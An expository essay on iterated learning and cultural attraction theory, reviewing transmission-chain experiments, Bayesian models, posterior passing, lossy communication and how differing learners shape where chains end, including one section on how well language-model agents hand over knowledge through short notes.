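Some of these explanations are easy to test. The coin flips show that the procedure does not always produce regularity. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) controlled for keyboard habits. People in their chains of ten memorised 15 strings of consonants and typed them from memory. As *The language faculty that wasn't* explains, the researchers then swapped the letters, for example by replacing every X with a T, before the next person saw the strings. This kept the structure of the strings but removed any advantage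 a string had because it was easy to type or looked like a familiar abbreviation. In rhythm experiments, the way hands move could also affect the results. A limit that all hands share could help to explain why every group favours simple ratios, but not why the groups favour different ones.

The effects of memory are harder to separate from those of expectation. Cornish and colleagues used meaningless strings that nobody had to use to communicate. The strings still developed statistical patterns like those of language, which the researchers attribute to the way people remember sequences in chunks. People may have had no expectations about which strings were likely.

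Memory can also affect a chain in two ways. Material that is easier to take in survives while everything else changes, or people may fill gaps in their memory with what seems plausible. Badham and colleagues tried to isolate the second effect by studying a single step of a chain. People saw a grid of 16 squares, half of them black, for 1.5 seconds and then tried to reproduce it. Errors on different patterns resembled each other more than chance would explain, which suggests that people fill gaps in similar ways. If such errors make a pattern fit people's expectations better, the next person should find it easier to remember. The first experiment gave some evidence for this, but the second did not confirm it.

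Griffiths and Kalish count limits on working memory as part of the prior, so effects of memory do not refute their theory. But the more broadly the prior is defined, the less we can infer from an endpoint about what people believe. Separating memory limits from expectations matters in practice, because someone who revises a view over many years can make up for a poor memory by taking notes, but notes don't remove an expectation. The surprising result for Type VI categories appeared when people had everything in front of them, which suggests that such aids could change where a chain ends.

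Another problem is that a chain's endpoint depends on how people turn their beliefs into choices, as well as on their prior. Because maximisers exaggerate their prior, a strong prior can lead to the same endpoint as a weak one combined with a habit of choosing the likeliest option. Reali and Griffiths compared a model of samplers with a model of learners who always adopt a single best estimate of how common each name is. The sampler model fitted the students' choices better, assigning the next student's actual choices a typical probability of 0.41, against 0.30 for the other model.

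But neither model explains how quickly the second name disappeared. If an object starts with two equally common names, the fitted sampler model implies at least a 45% chance that both are still in use after four learners. In the ten real chains, no object had two names by then. Some students may have known that both names were in use and still chosen the more common one every time, just as someone might always say "sofa" while knowing that other people say "couch". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers have studied such biases in reproduction less than biases in learning. Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of bias by asking each student how often they had heard each name, as well as which name they would use.

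## What does cultural attraction theory add?

Expectations, memory limits and habits can all make a transmission chain drift in one direction, and experiments often fail to separate their effects. Cultural attraction theory treats them as the same kind of cause and adds causes outside the mind. The anthropologist Dan Sperber outlined the theory in a 1984 lecture and developed it in his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*. He argued that people usually rebuild a story, recipe or ritual from what they have seen and heard rather than copy it, and that they usually change it in the process. Culture stays stable because these changes tend to go in the same direction.

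### Stability without copying

Heintz (2018), in *Cultural Attraction Theory*, imagines a cook, Christine, who makes her boeuf bourguignon too salty and teaches the recipe to Pierre. Pierre shares the local taste for less salt, so his stew is closer to the usual one. A bad weaver can likewise pass on a good technique, because a skilled learner works out what the movements are for and performs them more efficiently. So a transmission chain can improve on its source as it moves away from it.

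Sperber illustrated the idea with a grid of 100 possible versions of an item. Each item produces one descendant on a neighbouring square, so no descendant is an exact copy. If moves towards certain squares are more likely, the items still end up clustered around those squares.

As a simpler example, suppose each retelling moves a story one step along a line, with a two-thirds chance of moving towards a central version and a one-third chance of moving away. From the central version, it moves one step to either side. Every retelling changes the story, but in the long run it spends 25% of its time at the central version and 81% within two steps of it. If both directions were equally likely, the versions would spread out without limit.

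*Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz) defines an attractor as a type of item that is common, and stays common, because of such biased changes. For example, the story "Little Red Riding Hood" is an attractor, but no single telling of it is. The paper compares an attractor to a centre of gravity, which summarises where a body's mass lies but does not pull on anything. The causes of the bias are called factors of attraction. Psychological factors include preferences, beliefs, skills and memories. Ecological factors lie outside the individual's mind and include the ingredients in local shops, the wind that makes sailing possible, and writing, which preserves stories that are hard to remember. Either kind can be global, like the length of a day, or local, like one football team's knowledge of its own weaknesses.

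### How this differs from the Bayesian account

Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, count experiments on iterated learning, including the chains of colour words, as studies of attraction under another name. But the Bayesian theorem is more exact: for samplers with a shared prior, it predicts the long-run share of every hypothesis, while an attractor only marks where versions cluster. In the experiments with bars and sliders, rising and falling lines could both count as attractors. From the prior, we could also predict how much more common the rising lines should be.

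However, attraction theory allows for more causes of drift than the theorem does. Kirby and colleagues secretly removed pictures with ambiguous names from the training material, and this filter was an ecological factor, which the theorem does not cover. Pierre's taste for less salt does not fit the theorem easily either, because he may know exactly how Christine cooks and still prefer to cook differently. Similarly, people who revise their values might drift towards views they would like to hold as well as views they find plausible.

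Attraction theory also allows for several attractors, where the starting point determines which one a chain reaches. By contrast, the starting point eventually stops mattering in a chain of samplers that can move between all hypotheses. *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* describes chains in which people passed on how often certain traits occurred in their own group and in another. After ten steps, the results formed four clusters. In one cluster, for example, a trait occurred in about 58% of the person's own group and 11% of the other. Which cluster a chain reached depended strongly on where it had started. There may be four attractors, or the chains may have had too little time to move far.

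### Bloodletting

For centuries, Western doctors treated patients by draining some of their blood. Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier asked in 2015 why this practice had been so widespread. It might have worked, prestigious physicians might have spread it, or people might find the idea naturally appealing.

They searched a large ethnographic database and found therapeutic bloodletting in 60 cultures, on every inhabited continent. Related cultures can inherit a practice from a common source, so they also checked a standard sample of one culture from each of 60 areas of the world, and found bloodletting in 15. Unrelated peoples used it for different illnesses, so medical benefits and the prestige of Western doctors are unlikely to explain its spread.

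Of 14 cultures with detailed descriptions, ten explained bloodletting as removing bad blood. The records mention where healers cut for 14 cultures, and in 11 of these, healers at least sometimes cut where the problem was, such as on the forehead for a headache. Europe was the only continent where cutting away from the problem was more common.

The researchers then had Americans pass stories about bloodletting along chains. When the healer in a story cut a part of the body other than the one that hurt, people often moved the cut near the pain as they retold it. The opposite change was much rarer. Familiarity is an unlikely explanation, because Americans are probably more familiar with the European practice.

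The chains are good evidence about where people expect the cut to be, but weaker evidence about why anyone bleeds patients at all, because the participants were retelling a story that already contained bloodletting, not choosing a treatment. The pull towards bloodletting seems modest, since the practice is missing from the records for three quarters of the sample.

### Eyes in portraits

People pay more attention to a face that looks straight at them than to one that looks away. In a 2013 study, Olivier Morin predicted that if painters and their public share this bias, portraits should gradually shift towards a direct gaze wherever custom permits it. Scott-Phillips and colleagues explain that the best test is a tradition that once had a rule about gaze and later relaxed it. Morin studied two, Renaissance Europe and Korea under the Joseon dynasty, and found the predicted shift in both. It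 appeared in what painters chose to paint and in which portraits became popular.

The later study *Revisiting the Renaissance gaze through the eyes of machine learning* used software to analyse more than 2,000 digitised artworks, including European portraits, religious works and Japanese prints. It confirmed the Renaissance shift but found that the trend reversed after 1600. Portraits of famous people were more visible in later culture, but portraits with a direct gaze were not. People presumably still noticed eye contact after 1600, so the bias alone cannot explain both the rise and the fall. Something else, perhaps fashion, must have overcome it.

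### Does "attractor" explain anything?

It would be circular to say that portraits have a direct gaze because a direct gaze is an attractor, since "attractor" only means that such portraits are common and stay common. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse complained of "a certain tautology" in 1996. Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply that attractors are what the theory has to explain, and that it explains them by factors of attraction. They compare the objection to the old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is empty. Biologists answer that complaint by saying which feature helped an organism to survive and why, and these claims can turn out to be false.

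The philosopher Andrew Buskell asked whether the theory gives researchers enough guidance to study a particular case, since almost anything can be a factor of attraction. He also pointed out that many of its explanations rest on "psychological bets", such as the assumption that the mind consists of specialised capacities. Heintz, Blancke and Scott-Phillips (2019), in *Methods for studying cultural attraction*, concede that the theory is "only" a framework, and that its predictions come from combining it with psychology and history. They argue that the resulting explanations can fail because the psychology is wrong, the description of the cultural pattern is wrong, or the psychological factors don't cause the pattern.

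This answers the charge of circularity, but it requires independent evidence for each explanation. The portrait study meets this requirement better than most, because the evidence about eye contact did not come from paintings. If its defenders attributed the reversal after 1600 to some unspecified local factor, their explanation would be circular again. The Bayesian account also risks circularity when researchers estimate a prior from the same chains that the prior is supposed to explain.

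### Copying or rebuilding?

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich and others explain culture mainly by copying and selection. In their view, people copy fairly accurately but choose what or whom to copy, so some variants become more common and others rarer. For example, a first name becomes popular because more parents choose it, not because they misremember other names.

In a 2002 model that Acerbi and Mesoudi describe, Henrich and Boyd argued that selection decides the outcome even when attraction is strong. Suppose views about the moon range from "a being with intentions" to "a big rock", and learners shift whatever they hear towards the nearer extreme. If people also prefer to learn from those closer to the rock view, and at least one person starts close enough to it, everyone ends up with that view, even if the other extreme has a much stronger pull.

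Claidière and Sperber replied in 2007 that this result depends on selection favouring one of the attractors. If people most admire a mixed view instead, learners still shift it towards an extreme, and the population ends up at whichever extreme is closer to the admired view. They also objected that people in the model can never escape an attractor's pull. If people can escape, the outcome depends on how strong selection is relative to attraction.

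Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas compared the two processes experimentally, using stories with more and less disgusting details. When people retold the stories from memory, the disgusting parts survived better. When people could choose which stories to read and pass on but couldn't change them, the more disgusting ones again survived better. Selection seems to have had the larger effect, since the less disgusting material disappeared completely from those chains but not from the retellings.

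Part of the dispute is about how to describe the same events. In another experiment, people passed on several stories at once. Those about social life survived with little distortion, while the others mostly vanished. We can say that every learner transformed the whole set of stories they knew, or that people kept some stories and dropped others. Acerbi and Mesoudi think neither description is the correct one. They also object to a broader definition of attraction that includes selection, because attraction would then cover every directional change in culture.

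But researchers also disagree about what keeps culture stable. In biology, one mechanism copies genes and the environment determines which of them spread. Scott-Phillips and colleagues argue that culture has no such division, because the same mental processes both preserve an idea and change it. Morin (2016) adds in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that people pass on culture largely through argument, communication and selective trust, which may not be meant for faithful copying.

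A recent experiment shows that selection does not always overcome an appealing mistake. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people in 40 chains to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. All three worked equally well, but blue was the cheapest. Average scores rose by about 17 points per generation when the plants were grey, but did not improve significantly when they were coloured. Many people matched the nutrients to the coloured plants, giving red to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones, which cost about five times as much as the best solution.

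People in both groups usually chose to learn from the highest scorer they could see, 72% of the time with grey plants and 78% with coloured ones. But with coloured plants they tried fewer different solutions, so there were fewer to select from. Scores also depended heavily on luck. Feeding all nine plants could produce anything from 540 to 900 points, while matching the colours used only about 80 points more than the best solution, so learners could easily mistake a lucky colour-matcher for a good teacher.

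### When copying is accurate

Accurate copying can make even a weak attraction matter more. *The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission* (Miśta 2018) simulates items moving around a square with two attractors. When copying was accurate, so that each step changed the items only slightly, 39% ended up close to an attractor, compared with 17% when the changes were large. Chance alone would put about 6% there. With small changes and half the strength of attraction, the figure was again 17%, so accurate copying can make up for a weaker pull.

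Acerbi and de Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, give a formula for this effect. They consider a trait that can take any value on a scale. At each step, people move a fraction *α* of the way towards a value they all prefer and a fraction *β* of the way towards the average of three randomly chosen others, and they make random errors with variance *σ*². The population's average moves to the preferred value however small *α* is, and individuals end up spread around it with a variance of

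*σ*² / (2*α* + 2*β*)

Suppose people ignore each other and each step closes 1% of the distance to the preferred value. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, people end up spread around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.7. With errors a tenth as large, the spread is 0.07. In both cases, the average takes 69 steps to cover half the distance.

For Bayesian samplers, by contrast, more data leaves the long-run spread unchanged, because it also weakens the pull of the prior. Greater accuracy tightens the cluster only if it doesn't also weaken the pull. Pierre's taste meets this condition, since he would use less salt however well he remembered Christine's recipe.

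Acerbi and de Courson also modeled a choice between two options, A and B, in which people slightly prefer A. If people copy prestigious individuals, who on average choose A as often as others do, everyone eventually adopts A, and stronger prestige makes this happen sooner. Prestige adds randomness by reducing the number of people whom others copy, but only the preference consistently favors one option. However, the model is built so that nobody switches back once everyone has A. Even so, it suggests that a practice can become nearly universal without anyone strongly preferring it.

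Conformity can prevent this outcome. In their model, each person looks at three others and adopts the majority's choice, and in addition a fraction *α* of those with B switch to A at each step. If *p* is the share of people with A, it changes at each step by

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) + *α*(1 − *p*)

When *α* is above one eighth, A always takes over. Below that, the outcome depends on A's starting share. If *α* is 5%, A takes over only if it starts with more than about 44% of the population, and otherwise it settles at about 6%. If the preference for A slowly grew stronger in a population where nearly everyone had B, A's share would rise to no more than 25% until *α* passed one eighth, and then A would spread to everyone.

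## When does a chain track the world instead of the learner?

A chain of samplers ends at the prior because each learner's only evidence about the right hypothesis comes from the previous learner. Outside the laboratory, people usually have some evidence of their own. Whether that evidence also helps later learners depends on what people pass on.

Aaron Beppu and Thomas Griffiths compared two kinds of chain in 2009, and *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) summarises their results. In the first, each learner sees fresh examples from the world mixed with examples the previous learner produced, and treats both alike. In the long run, these learners do no better than someone who sees only the fresh examples. In the second, which Beppu and Griffiths called posterior passing, each learner sees fresh examples and also receives the previous learner's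 whole posterior. Learners in these chains eventually find the truth, however few fresh examples each one gets.

### Why inherited examples add so little

Suppose B is the true language in the rabbit and squirrel case, and a fresh example is a native speaker's reaction to one animal. Native speakers make a mistake one time in twenty, like everyone else, and learners still start with a prior of 40% on B. In a plain chain that begins with a speaker of B, the fifth learner has a 41% chance of adopting B. A learner who hears one native speaker and nobody from the chain has a 64% chance. If every learner hears both a native speaker and the previous learner, the chance of adopting B settles at 66% in the long run.

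A simpler case shows why the previous learner helps so little. If all learners in a chain hear the same fresh example, each combines it with the prior, and the result works like a new shared prior. The theorem then applies as before, and the chain ends at this new prior. Averaged over the examples that a native speaker might produce, B's share is 64%, the same as for a lone learner. The other two percentage points arise because successive learners hear different reactions, so the previous learner's behaviour provides a little evidence that the next one has not heard. Fresh evidence therefore moves the endpoint towards the truth but does not accumulate along the chain.

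### Passing on the whole posterior

Posterior passing is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of B's probability divided by A's. With a prior of 40% on B, the log-odds start at −0.41. Each new piece of evidence then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A shout at a squirrel adds 2.94, silence at a squirrel subtracts 2.94, and a rabbit changes nothing. If B is true, the average change per fresh example is

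0.475 × 2.94 − 0.025 × 2.94 = 1.32

After five learners have each seen one fresh example, the average log-odds are 6.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.998 for B. In one chain in 32, all five examples are rabbits, and the probability of B is still the prior. Across all chains, a fifth learner who samples from the posterior adopts B 94% of the time, and a tenth learner 99%.

When learners pass on examples, each of them applies the prior again. If they pass on their posteriors instead, each learner starts from the previous learner's posterior, so the prior counts only once, at the start of the chain. The fifth learner then has the same posterior as a single person who has seen all five examples.

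Beppu and Griffiths also tested both kinds of chain with people who had to learn how one quantity depends on another. When participants passed on examples that looked just like new observations, the chains did no better than individuals who saw only data from the world. The chains eventually reached the correct relation when participants instead passed on their whole theory of it.

Posterior passing works only if each learner's evidence is new. Suppose the first learner observes a native speaker mistakenly staying silent at a squirrel, and the next four learners each count that same silence again as new evidence. The fifth learner's probability for B is then less than one in a million.

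A milder form of this error can push even a chain of samplers past its prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) imagine jurors who vote one after another, each seeing the previous vote. The same trial has left each juror 60% confident that the plaintiff should win, so the previous vote contains no new evidence. Suppose the jurors treat it as 90% reliable anyway. After a vote for the defendant, the next juror votes for the plaintiff 14% of the time, while the reverse change happens 7% of the time. In the long run, 67% of votes go to the plaintiff.

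### Conclusions without the evidence

People usually tell each other their conclusions, not everything they believe about a subject and how confident they are in each possibility. Whalen and colleagues tested this kind of transmission with 927 people in 45 chains, who decided which of eight blocks were "blickets". A detector lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time for any other block. Each person saw the detector tested five times on two, four or six of the blocks, and also received the previous person's sorting of all eight.

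The chains had 30, 15 or 10 people, so that each chain saw 60 blocks tested in total, counting repeats. Sixty tests are more than enough for one person with a good memory to sort all eight blocks correctly. Whalen and colleagues found that accuracy improved along the chains, but in most conditions it levelled off at a point that depended on how hard the category was and how many blocks each person saw. Their models of people who pass on a single conclusion predicted this plateau, while a model of posterior passing predicted that every chain would find the right answer. A plain list of blickets does not show which blocks the previous person saw tested and which they guessed, so the next person cannot tell which labels to trust.

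Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, studied learners who try to pass on their whole posterior through a message with limited capacity. Their simulated learners estimate how often three outcomes occur, when the true frequencies are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner makes one observation and sends a compressed version of the resulting belief to the next learner. The researchers measured capacity in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

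After 20 learners, chains with fewer than about 6 bits per message did worse than a single learner who started without any opinion. Between roughly 7.5 and 10 bits, many chains got worse at first, then improved and levelled off. Above 10 bits, they did almost as well as chains with perfect communication. Small differences in capacity therefore had a large effect on what the chain could learn, although the exact thresholds depend on the task.

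Poor communication did harm because the learners trusted whatever messages they received. When messages could carry no information, every learner started with the same default belief, equivalent to having already seen each of the three outcomes three times. One real observation can do little to shift a belief based on nine imaginary ones. Messages of two or three bits were even worse. A learner who knew how unreliable the messages were could avoid the harm by ignoring them, and Prystawski and colleagues expect that animals in this position would rely on their own experience.

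They also proved a limit on how well any such chain can do. If *M* candidate answers are equally likely at the start, the probability that the chain ends with the wrong one is at least

1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *M*

Here *I* is the smaller of two totals: the information passed between learners, summed over all steps, and the information about the truth in the starting belief and all the observations. So neither good communication nor good evidence is enough without the other. With 1,024 candidates and *I* equal to four bits, for example, the chain is wrong at least half of the time. But because *I* adds up over the steps, the limit soon becomes weak. At one bit per step, it rules out nothing after nine steps, so it cannot explain why the simulated chains levelled off.

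### What language-model agents hand over

Software agents built on language models face the same problem when a task outlasts the text they can keep in view and they continue from a short summary of their own work. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the resulting loss in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. One agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. For comparison, eight agents played once each, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. The starting situation changed every time, so passing on a rule was useful but passing on a list of moves was not.

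All six models learned less in the chain than an agent with a full memory did. The shortfall was 19% of that agent's gain from experience for the best model, GPT-6 Astra, and 26% to 48% for the others. By the eighth agent, the chains had reached the level a single agent reached after two and a half to four games, depending on the model. Lack of space was not the main problem, since a human-designed note stated all the rules of each game within 300 characters, and agents who received it nearly always did well.

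Liu separated the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. Agents who received the complete record of earlier games did about as well as the agent who had played them, so the loss did not come from replacing the agent. In another version, the next player still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the whole record. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Choosing games for their large losses can exaggerate the recovery, because some of those losses would have been bad luck. But across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol still recovered about three fifths of its loss.

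Most of the damage to the two stronger models therefore came from summarizing summaries. A rule that takes several games to work out first appears as a set of puzzling observations, and a writer who doesn't yet see why they matter leaves them out. A correct statement in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes survived into the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, but the next writer repeated them 60% of the time and corrected them 16% of the time. Asking for evidence or a list of open questions did not help. Longer notes did, probably because they had room for observations as well as conclusions.

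People may do better. Liu contrasts these results with a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games and learned roughly as fast as individuals who could keep playing. However, those players did not face a new starting situation each time, and their games may have been easier to work out quickly.

### When the world shapes the examples

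The world can also affect a chain through the situations that people talk about. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that a learner's view of the language implies nothing about which situations are common. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped this assumption. If someone expects words to mark natural groups of things, then seeing the things is already evidence about the language, before anyone speaks. Perfors and Navarro derived the long-run share of a language *h* as approximately

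Σ<sub>*x*</sub> P(*h* | *x*) × Q(*x*)

where *x* is a set of situations that a learner might meet and Q(*x*) is how often the world produces it. The chain then ends at the beliefs that learners would have, on average, after seeing the world but hearing nobody.

The derivation assumes that each learner's sample represents the world well, which Perfors and Navarro call a relatively weak assumption. It matters a lot when samples are small. Suppose people who consider language B expect half of all animals to be squirrels, people who consider A expect one in ten, and half really are squirrels. With one animal per learner, the formula gives B a long-run share of 52%, but the exact figure is 37%, below its prior of 40%. A rabbit is evidence for A and gives no information about the previous learner's language, so rabbits cause many switches to A. Squirrels are evidence for B, but they also show which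 language the previous learner used, and learners then tend to keep that language. With five animals each, B's share rises to 53%, but the formula gives 76%.

Perfors and Navarro also ran an experiment in which people learned names for 36 squares that differed in size and shade. The sizes fell into two clearly separate groups in one condition, the shades did in a second, and neither did in a third. Each condition had two chains of 20 people, which began with a random name for every square. The researchers scored how well the final names matched a division by size and a division by shade, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match. Where the sizes formed groups, the names scored 0.70 for size and 0.08 for shade. Where the shades formed groups, the names scored 0.70 for shade and 0.07 for size. Without groups, both scores were close to zero.

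Each condition had only two chains, but the difference is large, and the researchers did not filter the names. The structure of the squares affected which distinctions the names marked, but it could not make any name correct, because there were no facts about the names for participants to discover.

### The need to communicate

Communication also puts pressure on a chain. In the earlier experiment with alien languages, a hidden filter took the place of the need to be understood. In 2015, Kirby, Monica Tamariz and others had pairs of people communicate. The names developed reusable parts when new pairs kept replacing the old ones. When the same two people kept talking, they could use unrelated names because nobody new had to learn them.

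Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, used Kirby's early simulations of iterated learning to object to Beppu and Griffiths. She takes them to claim that culture can accumulate only if people communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. If so, she argues, nobody could explain how people first became able to communicate such beliefs.

Her objection defeats the general claim but not the mathematical result. A language improves when people can learn it more easily and understand each other better, and every conversation tests whether they do. No further fact determines which language is right. Beppu and Griffiths's learners, by contrast, were trying to find a relation that stays the same whatever they believe, and a chain can settle on a theory of such a relation that is convenient but false.

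### A compromise between bias and success

Many practical tasks combine both features. A canoe builder starts from an inherited design, remembers it imperfectly, and can test changes on the water. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, modelled this with designs that vary along a scale. Each learner's memory of the inherited design moves a fraction *λ* of the way towards what the learner expects, and testing then moves the design towards the best one. If *g* measures the strength of this second pull, the chain settles on average at

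expected design + *g* / (*g* + *λ*) × (best design − expected design)

For example, if *λ* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.1, the chain ends a third of the way from the expected design to the best one. More generations don't bring it any closer, because at that point each learner loses as much through memory as the next gains through testing.

An experiment tested the model with 1,250 people and virtual arrowheads, whose length and width determined how much food a hunt brought in. First, 250 people in 25 chains reproduced the previous person's arrowhead after seeing it for three seconds. The average of these reproductions served as an estimate of what people expected. The other 1,000 people also tried four variations before they passed on a design. They worked in four environments with different best designs, some close to what people expected and some far from it. The highest possible score was 1,000.

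| Distance of the best design from expectations (width, length) | Average score |
|---|---|
| 12 and 8 pixels | 950 |
| 28 and 8 pixels | 934 |
| 12 and 33 pixels | 883 |
| 28 and 33 pixels | 856 |

Scores stopped improving after the third generation. The designs ended about a third of the way from people's expectations to the best design, in both width and length. The task was not too hard, since simulated learners who tried random variations on an exact copy reached the best design in all four environments. In every environment, people who tested their designs scored better than people who only reproduced what they saw. But testing could not remove the bias, because every new person reintroduced it.

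Each participant had only one predecessor. Thompson and Griffiths leave open whether choosing among several would weaken or strengthen the effect of bias. In Prystawski and colleagues' simulations, learners who chose successful teachers could make up for some of the information lost in communication. But those learners could recognise success, which people judging a theory may not be able to do.

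### Do biased scientists get nearer the truth?

The philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt argued in 2012 that science can approach the truth even if individual scientists are strongly biased. Scientists once assumed, for instance, that only one human-like species existed at any time, perhaps because people intuitively set themselves apart from other animals. To show how a community might overcome such errors, De Cruz and De Smedt borrowed a model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich had built to explain how societies lose complex skills.

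In this model, every scientist tries to adopt the most accurate theory in the previous generation. Most end up with a worse version, but a few happen to improve on it, and the best of these becomes the model for the next generation. The average accuracy changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* is how much accuracy a typical copy loses, *β* is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of scientists. Larger communities produce more lucky improvements and can therefore tolerate stronger biases. De Cruz and De Smedt's example was biology, which grew from about 60 researchers in 1760 to 240 in 1860. If *β* is 1, a community of 60 makes progress as long as *α* is below 4.7, and a community of 240 as long as it is below 6.1.

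Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Modelling the truth of scientific beliefs with cultural evolutionary theory*, objected that this model assumes much of what it is supposed to show, because its scientists always recognise the most accurate theory and bias affects them only when they copy it. This assumption was cautious for Henrich's purpose, since if people can lose a skill even when they always learn from the best, they can certainly lose it when they don't. But in an argument that science makes progress, it favours the conclusion. Vaesen and Houkes also find it implausible that a bias would distort how scientists copy a theory but not how they judge it. Someone who finds evolution hard to accept because living things seem designed will probably also misjudge the evidence for it.

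They replaced the assumption with several other ways of choosing a theory. When simulated scientists conformed to the most common view or chose at random, a larger community brought no progress. When their chance of adopting a theory was proportional to its accuracy, growth helped small communities, but the benefit disappeared once a community reached a few hundred scientists, even if they ignored the worst 90% of theories. Only scientists who always found the best theory kept benefiting from growth.

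The biology of 1760 to 1860 falls within the range where a moderate preference for accurate theories would be enough, so De Cruz and De Smedt may be right about their own example. As Vaesen and Houkes acknowledge, nobody knows which of these rules real scientists follow. The simulations also fix how strongly accuracy affects each choice, without modelling the experiments and observations scientists would need to detect it. Without such evidence, a community of any size would have no way to prefer the more accurate theory.

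## What happens when the learners in a chain differ?

A chain of samplers ends at the prior only if all the learners share one. Real people differ in what they expect and in how much evidence they need to change their minds. Learners who are hard to persuade have more influence on where a mixed chain ends, so it usually doesn't end at the average of its learners' priors.

### Why the endpoint is a weighted average

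Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and a learner's teacher speaks A with probability *q*. The learner then adopts A with probability

*w* × *e* + (1 − *w*) × *q*

Here *e* is the long-run share of A in a chain made up only of such learners. For samplers, it equals their prior probability of A. The weight *w* is the probability of switching from A to B plus the probability of switching from B to A. It is higher when the teacher has less influence, so a learner who always adopts the teacher's language has a *w* of 0 and one who ignores the teacher has a *w* of 1.

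Now let two kinds of learner join the chain at random, in proportions *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. In the long run, the share of A must be the same before and after an average step, which gives

(*s*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>) / (*s*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose half the learners in the rabbit and squirrel example have a prior of 60% on A, and the other half are nearly certain of B, with a prior of 1% on A. When each learner sees one animal, *w* is 0.60 for the first group and 0.93 for the second, and the chain ends at 24%, below the average prior on A of 30.5%. If each learner sees five animals, the weights fall to 0.11 and 0.31, and the chain ends at 16%. The convinced learners gain influence because the open-minded learners' weight falls by a larger factor.

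If the two kinds take turns instead, the chain alternates between two distributions. Let *x* be the share of A among open-minded learners and *y* the share among convinced ones. Each kind now hears only the other, so

*x* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>)*y* and *y* = *w*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *w*<sub>2</sub>)*x*

With one animal per learner, *x* is 37% and *y* is 4%. They average 20%, which is lower than the 24% for random order because every convinced learner now teaches an open-minded one.

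If all the learners in a mixed chain are equally hard to persuade, the chain ends at the plain average of their separate endpoints. This probably explains why Ferdinand and Zuidema found that result in their simulations of mixed groups of samplers. Navarro and colleagues point out that the priors in those simulations favoured different hypotheses but were equally strong.

### When a confident minority wins

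Navarro and colleagues simulated chains in which each learner hears ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and then produces ten more. Half the learners have a weak prior in favour of the rule, equivalent to having heard two sentences that follow it and one that breaks it. The other half have a stronger prior against it, equivalent to one sentence that follows it and ten that break it. On their own, the first group would follow the rule 67% of the time and the second 9%, an average of 38%. The mixed chain ended at 27%. The learners with the weak prior fell from 67% to 36%, while those with the strong prior rose only from 9% to 17.5%.

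The same formula explains these numbers. A learner whose prior is worth *k* imaginary sentences and who hears *n* real ones has a *w* of *k* / (*k* + *n*), which is 3/13 for the weak prior and 11/21 for the strong one. But the formula gives only the average, and the full distribution of responses in the mixed chain looked nothing like a mixture of the two priors.

In a more extreme version, 95% of the learners had no preference and 5% had a prior equivalent to hearing 101 sentences, 100 of which followed the rule. On average, the learners initially expected 52% of sentences to follow the rule, but the chain ended up following it almost 80% of the time. The result depends on how many sentences each learner hears, and the formula gives 78% for 100 sentences but only 61% for ten. When the learners were maximisers, nearly everyone adopted the rule. A maximiser with no preference reproduces the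 proportion it heard, so its *w* is zero and the other 5% alone determine the outcome.

Learners can also gain influence by ignoring others. Recall the jurors who lean 60% towards the plaintiff and put too much trust in the previous vote, so that 67% of their votes end up going to the plaintiff. Now suppose half of the jury ignores the previous vote and leans 60% towards the defendant. The jurors who ignore others have a *w* of 1, against 0.21 for the rest, and the plaintiff's share falls to 45%. (The paper gives 43%, which fits jurors who treat the previous vote as 95% reliable, as in Navarro and colleagues' earlier version, and not 90%.)

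Confident extremists do not always shift the average, however. In another set of simulations, every learner had a different expectation, and the relationship between confidence and expectation varied across six conditions. The average moved substantially in only one, where the most extreme learners were also the most confident and more of them were on one side. Equally confident extremists on both sides cancelled out. In the formula, the endpoint differs from the plain average only if *w* is correlated with the direction of people's views.

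### Australians and Americans

To test this with people, Navarro and colleagues asked who would become prime minister after the 2016 Australian election. The four options were the leaders of the two main parties, Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, and two retired prime ministers, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of Britain. Eighty people gave a probability for each. Australian students gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35%, while American online workers spread their probabilities almost evenly.

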